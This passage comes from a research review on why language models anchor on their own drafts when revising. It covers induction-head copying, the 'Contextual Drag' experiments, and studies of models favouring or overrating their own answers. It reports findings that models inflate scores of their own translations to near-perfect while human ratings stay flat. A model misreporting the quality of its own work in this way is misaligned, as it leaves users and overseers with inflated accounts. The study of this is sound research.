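In all of these experiments, the models revised their own drafts, so a preference for their own work could have added to the effect. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) largely avoided this problem in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limited a database command to deleting inactive users, so that the command would delete everyone. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve each flawed answer, once with a simulated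 user's comment on the error and once without.

The second half of the study used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had commented on a model's response. A filter removed comments that expressed only a personal wish, such as asking for a vegan version after requesting a pasta recipe. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue:

| Reviser and data | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
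| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

On the real conversations, feedback cut the share of unresolved issues from 30% to 11% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 74% to 47% for Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the planted errors without help, which fits the argument because those errors didn't come from gaps in its knowledge.

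The figures for real conversations are rough. When people rechecked a sample of the verdicts, their agreement with the judge had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The judge also graded revisions by whether they addressed the user's comment, which favours a reviser that has seen the comment.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a model judges badly on the same problems where it revises badly. They collected cases in which Qwen3-8B had fixed a planted error only with feedback, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the revisions made with and without it. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time on problems where it could fix the error unaided. The rate fell to 72.2% on problems where it had needed feedback.

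The drop supports the second step of the argument, that a model uses the same knowledge for both tasks, although some errors may be harder for any model to fix or to spot. The 72.2% is also evidence against a strong version of that step, because Gemini 3 Flash usually recognised a correction that it had failed to make by itself.

Recognition was less reliable in other comparisons. On the real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. It preferred that revision in 34% of the pairs from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B. A system that used such a judge to decide whether to accept a revision would often reject the corrected text.

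### What should follow if the view is right

If models anchor on their drafts only because they lack an error signal, a correct and specific critique should stop the anchoring in any model able to make the fix. *RefineBench* comes close to showing this for the strongest models. The netball refusal in *Seq@K* is harder to explain this way, since none of the revisions gave the reason that the feedback asked for.

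Seeing the draft also shouldn't matter if the model could have solved the problem without it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in nine out of ten fresh conversations. It evidently has the knowledge to reject a wrong draft, so it should usually switch to the right answer. If it keeps the wrong draft much more than one time in ten, the reason can't be a lack of knowledge, and the draft has made its answers worse.

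A defender of the view could reply that a neat but mistaken derivation can fool a checker who would have solved the problem correctly alone. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why ChatGPT approved so many wrong solutions. But if the text of the draft misleads the checker, a missing error signal is not a complete explanation.

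## The view that the text of the draft pulls the revision towards it

According to the second explanation, the words, numbers and steps of a draft become more likely to appear in the revision because they are in the context, no matter who wrote them and even if the model has judged them wrong. This explanation predicts that a wrong draft will do harm even on problems the model can often solve without a draft.

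The idea comes from how language models learn, which is by predicting the next token in large amounts of text. Text often repeats itself. An article that names a person in its first paragraph will probably name her again, and a program that defines a variable will probably use it. A model therefore predicts better if it raises the probability of words that have already appeared. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied this ability in 34 models and traced at least part of it to a mechanism called induction heads.

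### How a model copies from its context

A model looks back at earlier text through its attention heads. For each new token, a head gives weight to some of the earlier positions and brings information from them forward. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern, with the help of another head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, the helper head stores a record of the token just before it.
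2. When the model reaches a token A, the induction head searches the context for a position whose record shows A. This is the position right after an earlier A.
3. The induction head takes the token at that position, B, and raises the probability that B comes next.

If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, induction heads raise the probability of B when A appears again, whatever the two tokens are. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the probability of "sat", then "on", and so on through the rest of the sentence. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, because memorised common phrases don't help the model predict them.

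Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931", and the right year is 1932. Without the draft, the model would give 1932 a probability of 60%, 1931 a probability of 20%, and all other years together 20%. When the revision reaches "The bridge opened in", induction heads find the same words in the draft and add 2 to the score for 1931. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiation, so this multiplies the weight of 1931 by e², or about 7.4:

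P(1931) = (0.20 × 7.4) / (0.60 + 0.20 × 7.4 + 0.20) ≈ 0.65

The probability of 1932 falls to about 26%, although the model knows as much about the bridge as before.

Small increases in the probability of each token also multiply over a sentence. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 50%, the exact sentence appears in about one attempt in a thousand. If the draft raises each probability to 90%, the sentence appears in about 35% of attempts.

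In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence that induction heads cause this sort of copying in small models, but mainly correlations for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the cause directly by switching off the induction heads in three models while the models predicted patterns of made-up tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

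Models can copy a text's meaning without copying its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words and their meanings. When they switched off the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A revision that rewords a draft but keeps its mistake, like the netball refusal, could come from this second kind of head, though nobody has checked.

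### Repetition and mere presence

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability that a language model gives to each token in it. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first, and they did the same for every token in thousands of sentences. A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of over 90% of the tokens, even in sentences made of random words. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. People almost never repeat a sentence like this. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia text that the researchers used repeat the one before.

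The model had only 750 million parameters and no training in conversation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. But a refinement loop that keeps every earlier version in the context creates this kind of self-reinforcing repetition. Sentences that started with a higher probability also gained probability faster, and a model usually assigns high probability to its own output. A draft could therefore have a stronger pull on the model that wrote it than on other models, even if that model neither recognises the draft nor prefers its own work.

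A token can gain probability even without a matching phrase. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short fact or a single random word before a question. Putting "Promotion" before a question about where Greece is made "Promotion" a more likely answer. They call this contextual entrainment and found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The probability of such tokens often rose 10- to 100-fold, but it typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so most remained unlikely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia".

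Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences in 26 models. For a sentence c placed before a question q, they calculated the average over its tokens of

log P(token | c, q, earlier tokens of c) − log P(token | q, earlier tokens of c)

A positive result means that seeing the sentence made the model more likely to produce it as an answer. The results were positive even when the sentence was false, but they were smaller in larger models. Liu and Chu largely removed the effect, with no loss of performance, by switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads. They found heads that served many kinds of fact. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also examines whether heads are shared in this way, because if each kind of fact had its own heads, each might need a separate search.

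Applying these results to whole drafts is an inference. The contexts were single facts or words, with no request to improve anything, and Liu and Chu turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. When a model revises a long solution, its context also includes instructions, a critique and its own new reasoning, any of which could outweigh the copying.

### Accuracy after reading a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the pull on full solutions. It covered 11 reasoning models and eight sets of problems, four from mathematics competitions and the others on science, general knowledge, reading code and the Game of 24. GPT-5 and two Gemini models were tested only on the mathematics because of the cost.

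For each problem set, Cheng and colleagues took drafts from the three open-weight models with the best scores, leaving out the models' long private reasoning. They kept only problems on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 653 of the 1,362 in the Game of 24.

Each model answered every problem 16 times without a draft and 16 times with a wrong one. The prompt with the draft told the model to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake and give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the draft was wrong, the model had to write a correct solution, and it could reuse any sound ideas. These are the shares of right answers, in percent, for six of the models on AIME 2024 and on HMMT 2025, another competition:

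| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | AIME 2024, wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, wrong draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B solved the AIME problems about half the time by itself, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it solved so few after reading a wrong solution. Even with five attempts, the chance that at least one was right fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

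GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's largest loss on the four competitions was about 6 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 4. The Gemini figures may contain a copying error, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have identical scores on AIME 2025 in all three conditions (no draft, one draft, two drafts).

Wrong drafts also lowered the open-weight models' scores outside mathematics. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one wrong draft lowered scores by 23 to 36 points and two lowered them by 26 to 49. Correct drafts generally raised scores by a lot. A pull towards the text would produce both the losses and the gains, but sensible use of a good solution would also produce the gains.

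Much of GPT-OSS-20B's loss in mathematics depended on the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but left the wrong draft in place, the model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 instead of 17.5%. Over the four competitions, it lost 5 to 16 points instead of 27 to 38. Removing the instruction made almost no difference on the Game of 24, and it lowered Nemotron-32B's score on GPQA from 49.4% to 39.4%. The best-known figure in the study therefore measures the combined effect of a wrong draft and the instruction to check it. Cheng and colleagues also did not test the checking prompt with an empty space in place of the draft, the control that Ning and colleagues used.

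### Measuring how closely a new solution follows the draft

Lower accuracy shows that a wrong draft does harm, but not that the new solution resembles the draft, because a model could fail in a completely new way. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test for this resemblance. Every solution in this game is an arithmetic expression, which can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into another.

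Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a wrong draft:

(8 − 4) × 6 + 2 = 26

A second attempt might be (8 − 4) × 6 − 2, which equals 22. It differs from the draft by one relabelled node, so the distance is 1. A correct solution, (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2), is five edits from the draft: relabelling the plus sign as a division sign, deleting the minus sign and the 4, and inserting both again next to the 2.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from solutions a model wrote after reading it, and from solutions the same model wrote without it. Across models, the solutions written after reading the draft were significantly closer to it on average, which is very close to the definition of anchoring. The gap remained when they deleted the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, so that permission didn't account for it.

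The average still includes runs in which the model judged the draft correct. The prompt allowed it to adopt the draft in those runs, so some solutions may be close to the draft only for that reason. Fresh solutions were also right more often, and a right solution cannot be identical to a wrong draft. Runs in which the model rejected the draft are therefore more informative than the average.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

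An unlabelled draft is also a piece of evidence. A model that is unsure of its answer might reasonably give some weight to the work of another good solver, and the draft would then change its answers without any copying. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues told the models several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and warned them not to copy it. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | Wrong draft | Same, with warning | Game of 24: no draft | Wrong draft | Same, with warning |
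| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |

The warning helped in most cases but rarely raised a model's score to what it was without a draft. In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B recovered most of its loss, but the solutions it wrote after the warning were still structurally closer to the draft than fresh solutions were. In mathematics, the warning had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score in all four competitions. If the models were simply copying the draft, a warning wouldn't be expected to lower scores, so something else about the prompt must have hurt these two models.

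On MMLU-Redux, the warning raised several scores above those achieved without a draft. Nemotron-32B, for example, scored 80.3% with the warning and 67.3% without a draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The multiple-choice format probably helped too, since a warning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. GPQA is also multiple-choice, but Nemotron-32B scored slightly lower there with the labelled draft (64.9%) than without a draft (66.8%).

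Cheng and colleagues also analysed only those runs without a warning in which the model had judged the draft solution "Incorrect". On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B was right in 93.3% of these runs, compared with 83.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B was right in only 28.5%, compared with 51.9% without a draft, even though it had correctly rejected the draft.

This selection favours high scores, because the model was probably reasoning well in runs where its verdict was correct. Nemotron-32B's gain may be partly or wholly due to that. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is more convincing because it appeared despite the selection, but it did not occur in the Game of 24, where the model scored 79.0% after rejecting the draft and 78.5% without one.

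Even there, the solutions that models wrote after rejecting a draft were generally closer to it than fresh solutions were. A model can evidently reuse the structure of a rejected draft and still reach the right answer, so closeness alone is a poor measure of harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Nemotron models recovered and GPT-OSS-20B didn't because they were trained differently. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after rejecting a draft, it regained some of the performance it had lost.

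### Errors that lead to more errors

*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that mistakes of one type tend to occur together. The researchers took 100,000 Python files from public projects, cut each one off at the start of a function and had CodeGen models write the rest. They then used a program to check both the existing code and the new code for faults such as unused variables.

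When the existing code used an undefined name, the 2-billion-parameter model's new code also used one 26.3% of the time, 7.8 times as often as otherwise. The ratio was about 8 for unused variables and 215 for a formatting mistake, text marked as a template but left with no gap to fill. The last ratio is so high partly because that mistake was rare in other files, at about 0.1%.

Most of the faulty completions came after code without that type of fault. Only 26% of the completions with an undefined name followed code with the same problem, and under 9% of those with an unused variable did. The study is also correlational. The existing and new code belonged to the same file, and a file that depends on names defined elsewhere could lead to an undefined name in both parts without any copying. Nobody asked the models to revise anything, and these models are now several generations old.

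*FoE* (Forest of Errors), by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), looked at how one error leads to another within a reasoning trace. (*FoE*, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* and *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* each have a different Jiang as first author.) A language model located the errors in each trace, then scored how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. Each error with no earlier cause is the root of a tree, formed by the errors that follow from it.

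Jiang and colleagues then corrected errors by hand and let the model continue. When they corrected only a consequence, the root error kept producing new ones. Correcting the root error sharply slowed the growth of new errors, even when it had already led to some. If revisions work the same way, a critique that fixes a wrong total won't achieve much while the mistaken assumption that caused it remains in the context. This problem comes from logic as much as from copying, because any careful reader who accepts a false premise will keep drawing false conclusions from it.

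They also inserted prompts that told Qwen3-8B about an early error. During its first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions in the same trace, true corrections fell to about 5%. The model refused 31.1% of the time, and 64.2% of the time it made what they call a "fake correction", changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. By then there was much more text built on the error, which is consistent with the copying view, but the model also reflected less often and less thoroughly in its later solutions.

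The figures that Jiang and colleagues report for five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA imply that a wrong first solution stayed wrong in about 92% to 99% of cases. This could be because the first solution influenced the later ones or because the problems were hard, and telling these apart would require independent attempts at the same problems. Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, including for Qwen3-8B. Kang and colleagues found a small net gain for the same model, so the balance may depend on how researchers divide a trace into solutions.

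### Whose drafts, which problems and which mechanism

In the main experiments of *Contextual Drag*, every draft GPT-OSS-20B saw came from another model, so a preference for its own work can't have caused its losses. But this also makes the experiments less direct evidence about ordinary revision, in which the model usually reads its own draft. Cheng and colleagues did give GPT-OSS-20B its own output in a separate run of repeated refinement, and its accuracy fell there too.

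Who wrote a draft may matter as well as its words. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models corrected their own errors more often when researchers shifted the models' internal state along a direction linked to whether a text came from the user or the model. The erroneous text in the context stayed the same, so copying alone does not fully explain why models repeat their errors.

The choice of problems limits how far the results apply. Cheng and colleagues kept problems that good models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, where a small influence can change the answer. Drafts for easy problems are rarely wrong to begin with, so the average effect in daily use is probably smaller. The AIME 2024 figures also rest on only ten problems. Their margins of error are narrow because Cheng and colleagues sampled each problem many times, and are little guide to how the results would differ on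 ten other problems.

Attention heads may have copied parts of the draft, or the draft may have drawn the model's attention to one approach and away from others, as a hint does for a person. Similar structure alone doesn't show which happened, and evidence on model size doesn't settle the question either. Liu and Chu found that the tendency to repeat a sentence weakens as models grow. On AIME 2024, however, a wrong draft lowered Nemotron-32B's score slightly more than Nemotron-7B's (16 and 14 points). The two Qwen3 models lost about the same amount, but GPT-OSS-120B lost less than GPT-OSS-20B.

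A more decisive experiment would be to switch off the copying heads while a model rewrites a draft it has already rejected. If those heads cause the pull towards the draft, the new solutions should be no closer to it than solutions written from scratch. Niu and colleagues and Liu and Chu have developed ways to find such heads, but applied them to short factual questions.

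## The view that models favour an answer because it is their own

People tend to defend their own work, and a language model may do something similar when it revises. Researchers have tested three versions of this idea:

1. A model that judges its own text rates it higher than it deserves.
2. A model that can see it has already chosen an answer holds to that choice.
3. A model rejects valid fixes to its own text more often than an outsider would.

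The first version predicts anchoring only indirectly, when a model overrates its draft enough to leave it alone. A general preference for its own text gives the model no reason to choose the draft over a revision, because it writes both. The second version predicts that an answer will survive more often when the model sees it as its own than when the model isn't told who wrote it or is told that another author did. The third predicts that a model will reject corrections to its draft that another model would accept.

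Copying should happen whoever wrote the draft, as it seemed to in *Contextual Drag*, where models did worse after reading other models' wrong solutions. To distinguish copying from a bias towards one's own work, an experiment has to keep the text the same and change only who appears to have written it. Comparing a model's own drafts with another model's isn't enough, because a model may copy its own wording more even without that bias.

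### How models score their own output

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own output in a refinement loop. They tested six models, all now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, Llama-2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. Each model wrote a draft, criticised and scored it, and revised it for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

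Their first statistic is the average gap between the model's score and the true one:

Bias = (1/n) · Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the true quality of output i, and E[θ̂ᵢ] is the score that the model can be expected to give it. A positive bias means that the model overrates its work. Large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other, so the second statistic, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the errors are:

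dSkew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

Each x is the model's error on one output, the sums run over all pairs of outputs, and γ, here zero, is the point around which the statistic measures symmetry. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if they all have the same size and direction. Suppose a model overrates four translations by one point each and underrates a fifth by four points. Its bias is zero, but its distance skewness is 1 − 40/64, or about 0.38.

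The three tasks were translating into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that contains about 30 given words, and solving competition mathematics problems. A program could check the answers to the second and third tasks. For translation, Xu and colleagues mostly relied on an automatic comparison with a reference translation, but a graduate student also scored samples of the Yoruba translations from three models. A perfect translation scores 0, each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, and the lowest possible score is −25.

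| Model | Human score, draft | Human score, after ten rounds | Model's own score, draft | Model's own score, after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

The translations did not improve, but by the end the models rated them as almost perfect. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and its distance skewness from 0.45 to 0.69. The paper reports a starting bias of 9.6 for Gemini, but the two scores it gives differ by only 8.4. Bias also grew over the rounds in the other two tasks. In the word task, GPT-4 started with a larger bias than GPT-3.5-Turbo. About 40% of GPT-4's drafts already contained every word, compared with about 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and GPT-4 had trouble detecting the few words missing from the rest.

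Some of this growth may come from the rule for keeping revisions. If a judge's scores contain random errors, the version with the highest score is usually one the judge has overrated, even if the judge is fair on average. Xu and colleagues saw the same growth in an experiment without any revision, in which models wrote several translations and picked the one they scored highest. Llama-2-7B's bias was 8.8 points with one translation and 20.9 when it chose from 32. The rule can't explain the bias in the first drafts, though, since the models hadn't yet selected anything.

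A positive bias also doesn't show that a model favours its own work over others', because a lenient judge would overrate both. To check this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini score 100 translations by a separate translation system, then paraphrase them and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals, and all three models rated the paraphrases more generously than the originals, relative to true quality. But paraphrasing had made the translations worse, so a judge that missed the new errors would have given much the same result.

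Models may favour their own answers because they recognise them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell linearly with recognition. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the labels were swapped. On the other set, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

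Later work found that much of the apparent favouritism has other causes. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), stronger models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Judges still favour their own wrong answers mainly on problems they solve badly, and long reasoning before the verdict reduces this harmful preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant against this baseline, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference.

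### Holding to a choice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the second version by hiding a model's first answer from it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second prompt then asked for a final answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and it either gave no advice or included an answer attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers made up this advice, so they could control whether it agreed with the first answer.

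Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When it received no advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the reported averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. The hidden-answer condition without advice works as a re-solving baseline, so keeping 100% of visible answers instead of about 88% is anchoring as defined here.

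Keeping the first answer can be sensible for a model that has learned nothing new. But seeing its own answer also made Gemma more confident in it, raising the probability it gave that answer by about 0.21 on average. This increase was unjustified, because a single letter from its own earlier turn contains no new information about the city.

Opposing advice had a strong effect in the other direction. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time says A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B should become

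(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the model should lose about 17 points of confidence and still answer B. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lost on average 2.58 times as much confidence as the rule allows. In this example, that would take it down to about 36% and make it switch. When it was less than 77% confident, it switched more often than not even if the prompt described the adviser as right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. It gave agreeing advice almost exactly the right weight.

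Three other models also kept more of their answers when they could see them. These are the rates at which each model changed its answer after opposing advice:

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. Once an adviser disagreed, seeing its answer made almost no difference. A model like this would appear to resist changing its answers when asked to revise on its own, but to change them readily when criticised.

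### Testing commitment against copying

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments with Gemma to rule out the possibility that it kept a visible answer only because it was copying it. In the first, they asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was evidently reading the question again. The task was so easy, though, that Gemma's near-certainty about the right answer could have outweighed a moderate pull towards the visible one.

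Gemma might have kept its visible answers only because text in the context outweighs knowledge from training, so the second experiment used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed fewer of its answers when it could see them (17.2%, compared with 33.2% when it couldn't).

In the third, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Copying can't easily explain this, because Gemma could still have copied the visible answer. The new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have encouraged Gemma to change the answer. Still, this is the best evidence that a model can keep an answer because it takes the answer to be its own. The evidence comes from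 one small model and one-letter answers, and a draft essay or program contains much more text to copy.

A text's position in the conversation can also mark it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that they rated the same code patch as more correct when it appeared in their own turn than in the user's. Stating who wrote the patch made little difference.

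*Self-Correction Bench* made a similar comparison with correction instead of rating. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. With the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 in the user's message, for instance, a model pointed out the mistake. With the statement in its own reply, the model just ended its turn. The benchmark defines the blind spot as

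1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model that answers correctly 28% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without long reasoning was 64.5%.

The models hadn't written these errors, so the result concerns where an error appears in the conversation, and the benchmark's author limits the claim to that. The two conditions also differ in that the model continues an unfinished reply in one and answers a new message in the other. Ordinary revision falls between them, since the draft is in the model's earlier turn but the user has then asked for changes. When errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise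 most of the rest wherever those errors appeared.

### Rejecting a valid fix

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested the third version. The test needed fixes that were certainly valid, and using a language model to judge validity could have reintroduced the bias under study. They therefore used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word.

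The experiment went through these steps:

1. A model wrote a draft, sometimes under a system prompt that told it to rush, so that more drafts would fail.
2. The checker confirmed that the draft broke at least one instruction.
3. The researchers generated small edits and kept one that repaired a broken instruction without breaking any other.
4. The author of the draft accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, where the draft was its own previous turn.
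5. A model from another family saw the same task, draft and edit in a new conversation, with nothing to show who had written the draft, and made the same decision.

Each model decided three times at a temperature of 0.7. Neither knew that a program had approved the edit. The measure is the difference between their rejection rates:

G = rejection rate of the author − rejection rate of the fresh model

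G is how often models reject valid fixes to their own drafts minus how often fresh models reject them, so a positive G would mean that models resist fixes to their own work. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the fixes and fresh models rejected 20.4%, so G was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Models were slightly more willing to accept fixes to their own drafts, but the difference could be due to chance.

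Two smaller pilots had similar results. In one with 27 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts and fresh models both accepted 84.0% of the fixes. In an earlier one, models were only told whether they had written the draft. They accepted 44.3% of the fixes to drafts they were told were their own and 43.5% of the fixes to the others. Those rates were low because the prompt offered several nearly identical fixes at once, and the models called the fix redundant in about half of their rejections.

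The results for each author show a weakness in the main experiment:

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejects | Fresh model rejects | G, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

Models judging their own drafts all rejected about the same share of fixes, while the fresh models' rates differed by a factor of five. The large negative gaps for Claude and Llama are therefore probably due more to the strictness of the fresh models than to Claude's and Llama's leniency towards fixes to their own drafts. Strict fresh models could also have pulled the pooled average down and hidden a real reluctance among models to accept fixes to their own work. The pooled interval's upper end of +2.7 doesn't rule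 this out, because the interval covers only chance variation between drafts. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they recommend having every other model family judge each draft.

They also sorted the reasons the author models gave for their 39 rejections. In 38 cases, the stated reason was that the fix was inadequate or damaged something else, and in the other it was only a preference for the original. One objection was that an edit added the required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme. This objection is fair, because the checker tests only the listed instructions, so a "valid" fix can still make a text worse. The stated reasons are weaker evidence about motive, because a model defending its own draft could also find fault with the fix.

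The result covers cheap, mid-tier models and simple instructions. Guey and Bougault avoided the strongest models because those would have left too few errors to fix. A model might resist changes to an argument or a style more than changes to its use of capital letters. The models also only had to accept or reject an edit that someone else had written. A model that accepts every such edit could still repeat its mistakes when it rewrites the whole text.

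This need not conflict with the blind spot reported in *Self-Correction Bench*. The models there had to notice an error without help, while Guey and Bougault offered theirs a specific edit. Perhaps placing text in a model's own turn makes the model less likely to look for errors in it but no less likely to accept a fix. The GPT-4o results in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment would fit that explanation.

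### How a biased score can stop a loop

The only direct test of the third version found no support for it. The second has good support for short answers, especially when nobody disagrees with the model. Overrating is well documented in older models, although it is less clear how much of it depends on the text being their own. It may affect revision mainly through the rules that decide which drafts a loop keeps and when it stops.

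One of GPT-4's translations from Yoruba illustrates this. The original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's draft described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. The first revision changed some wording but kept the mistakes. GPT-4 raised its score to −10, while the human lowered theirs to −12. The second revision still described four rats with diabetes. The human gave it −11, and GPT-4 gave it 0, the highest possible score.

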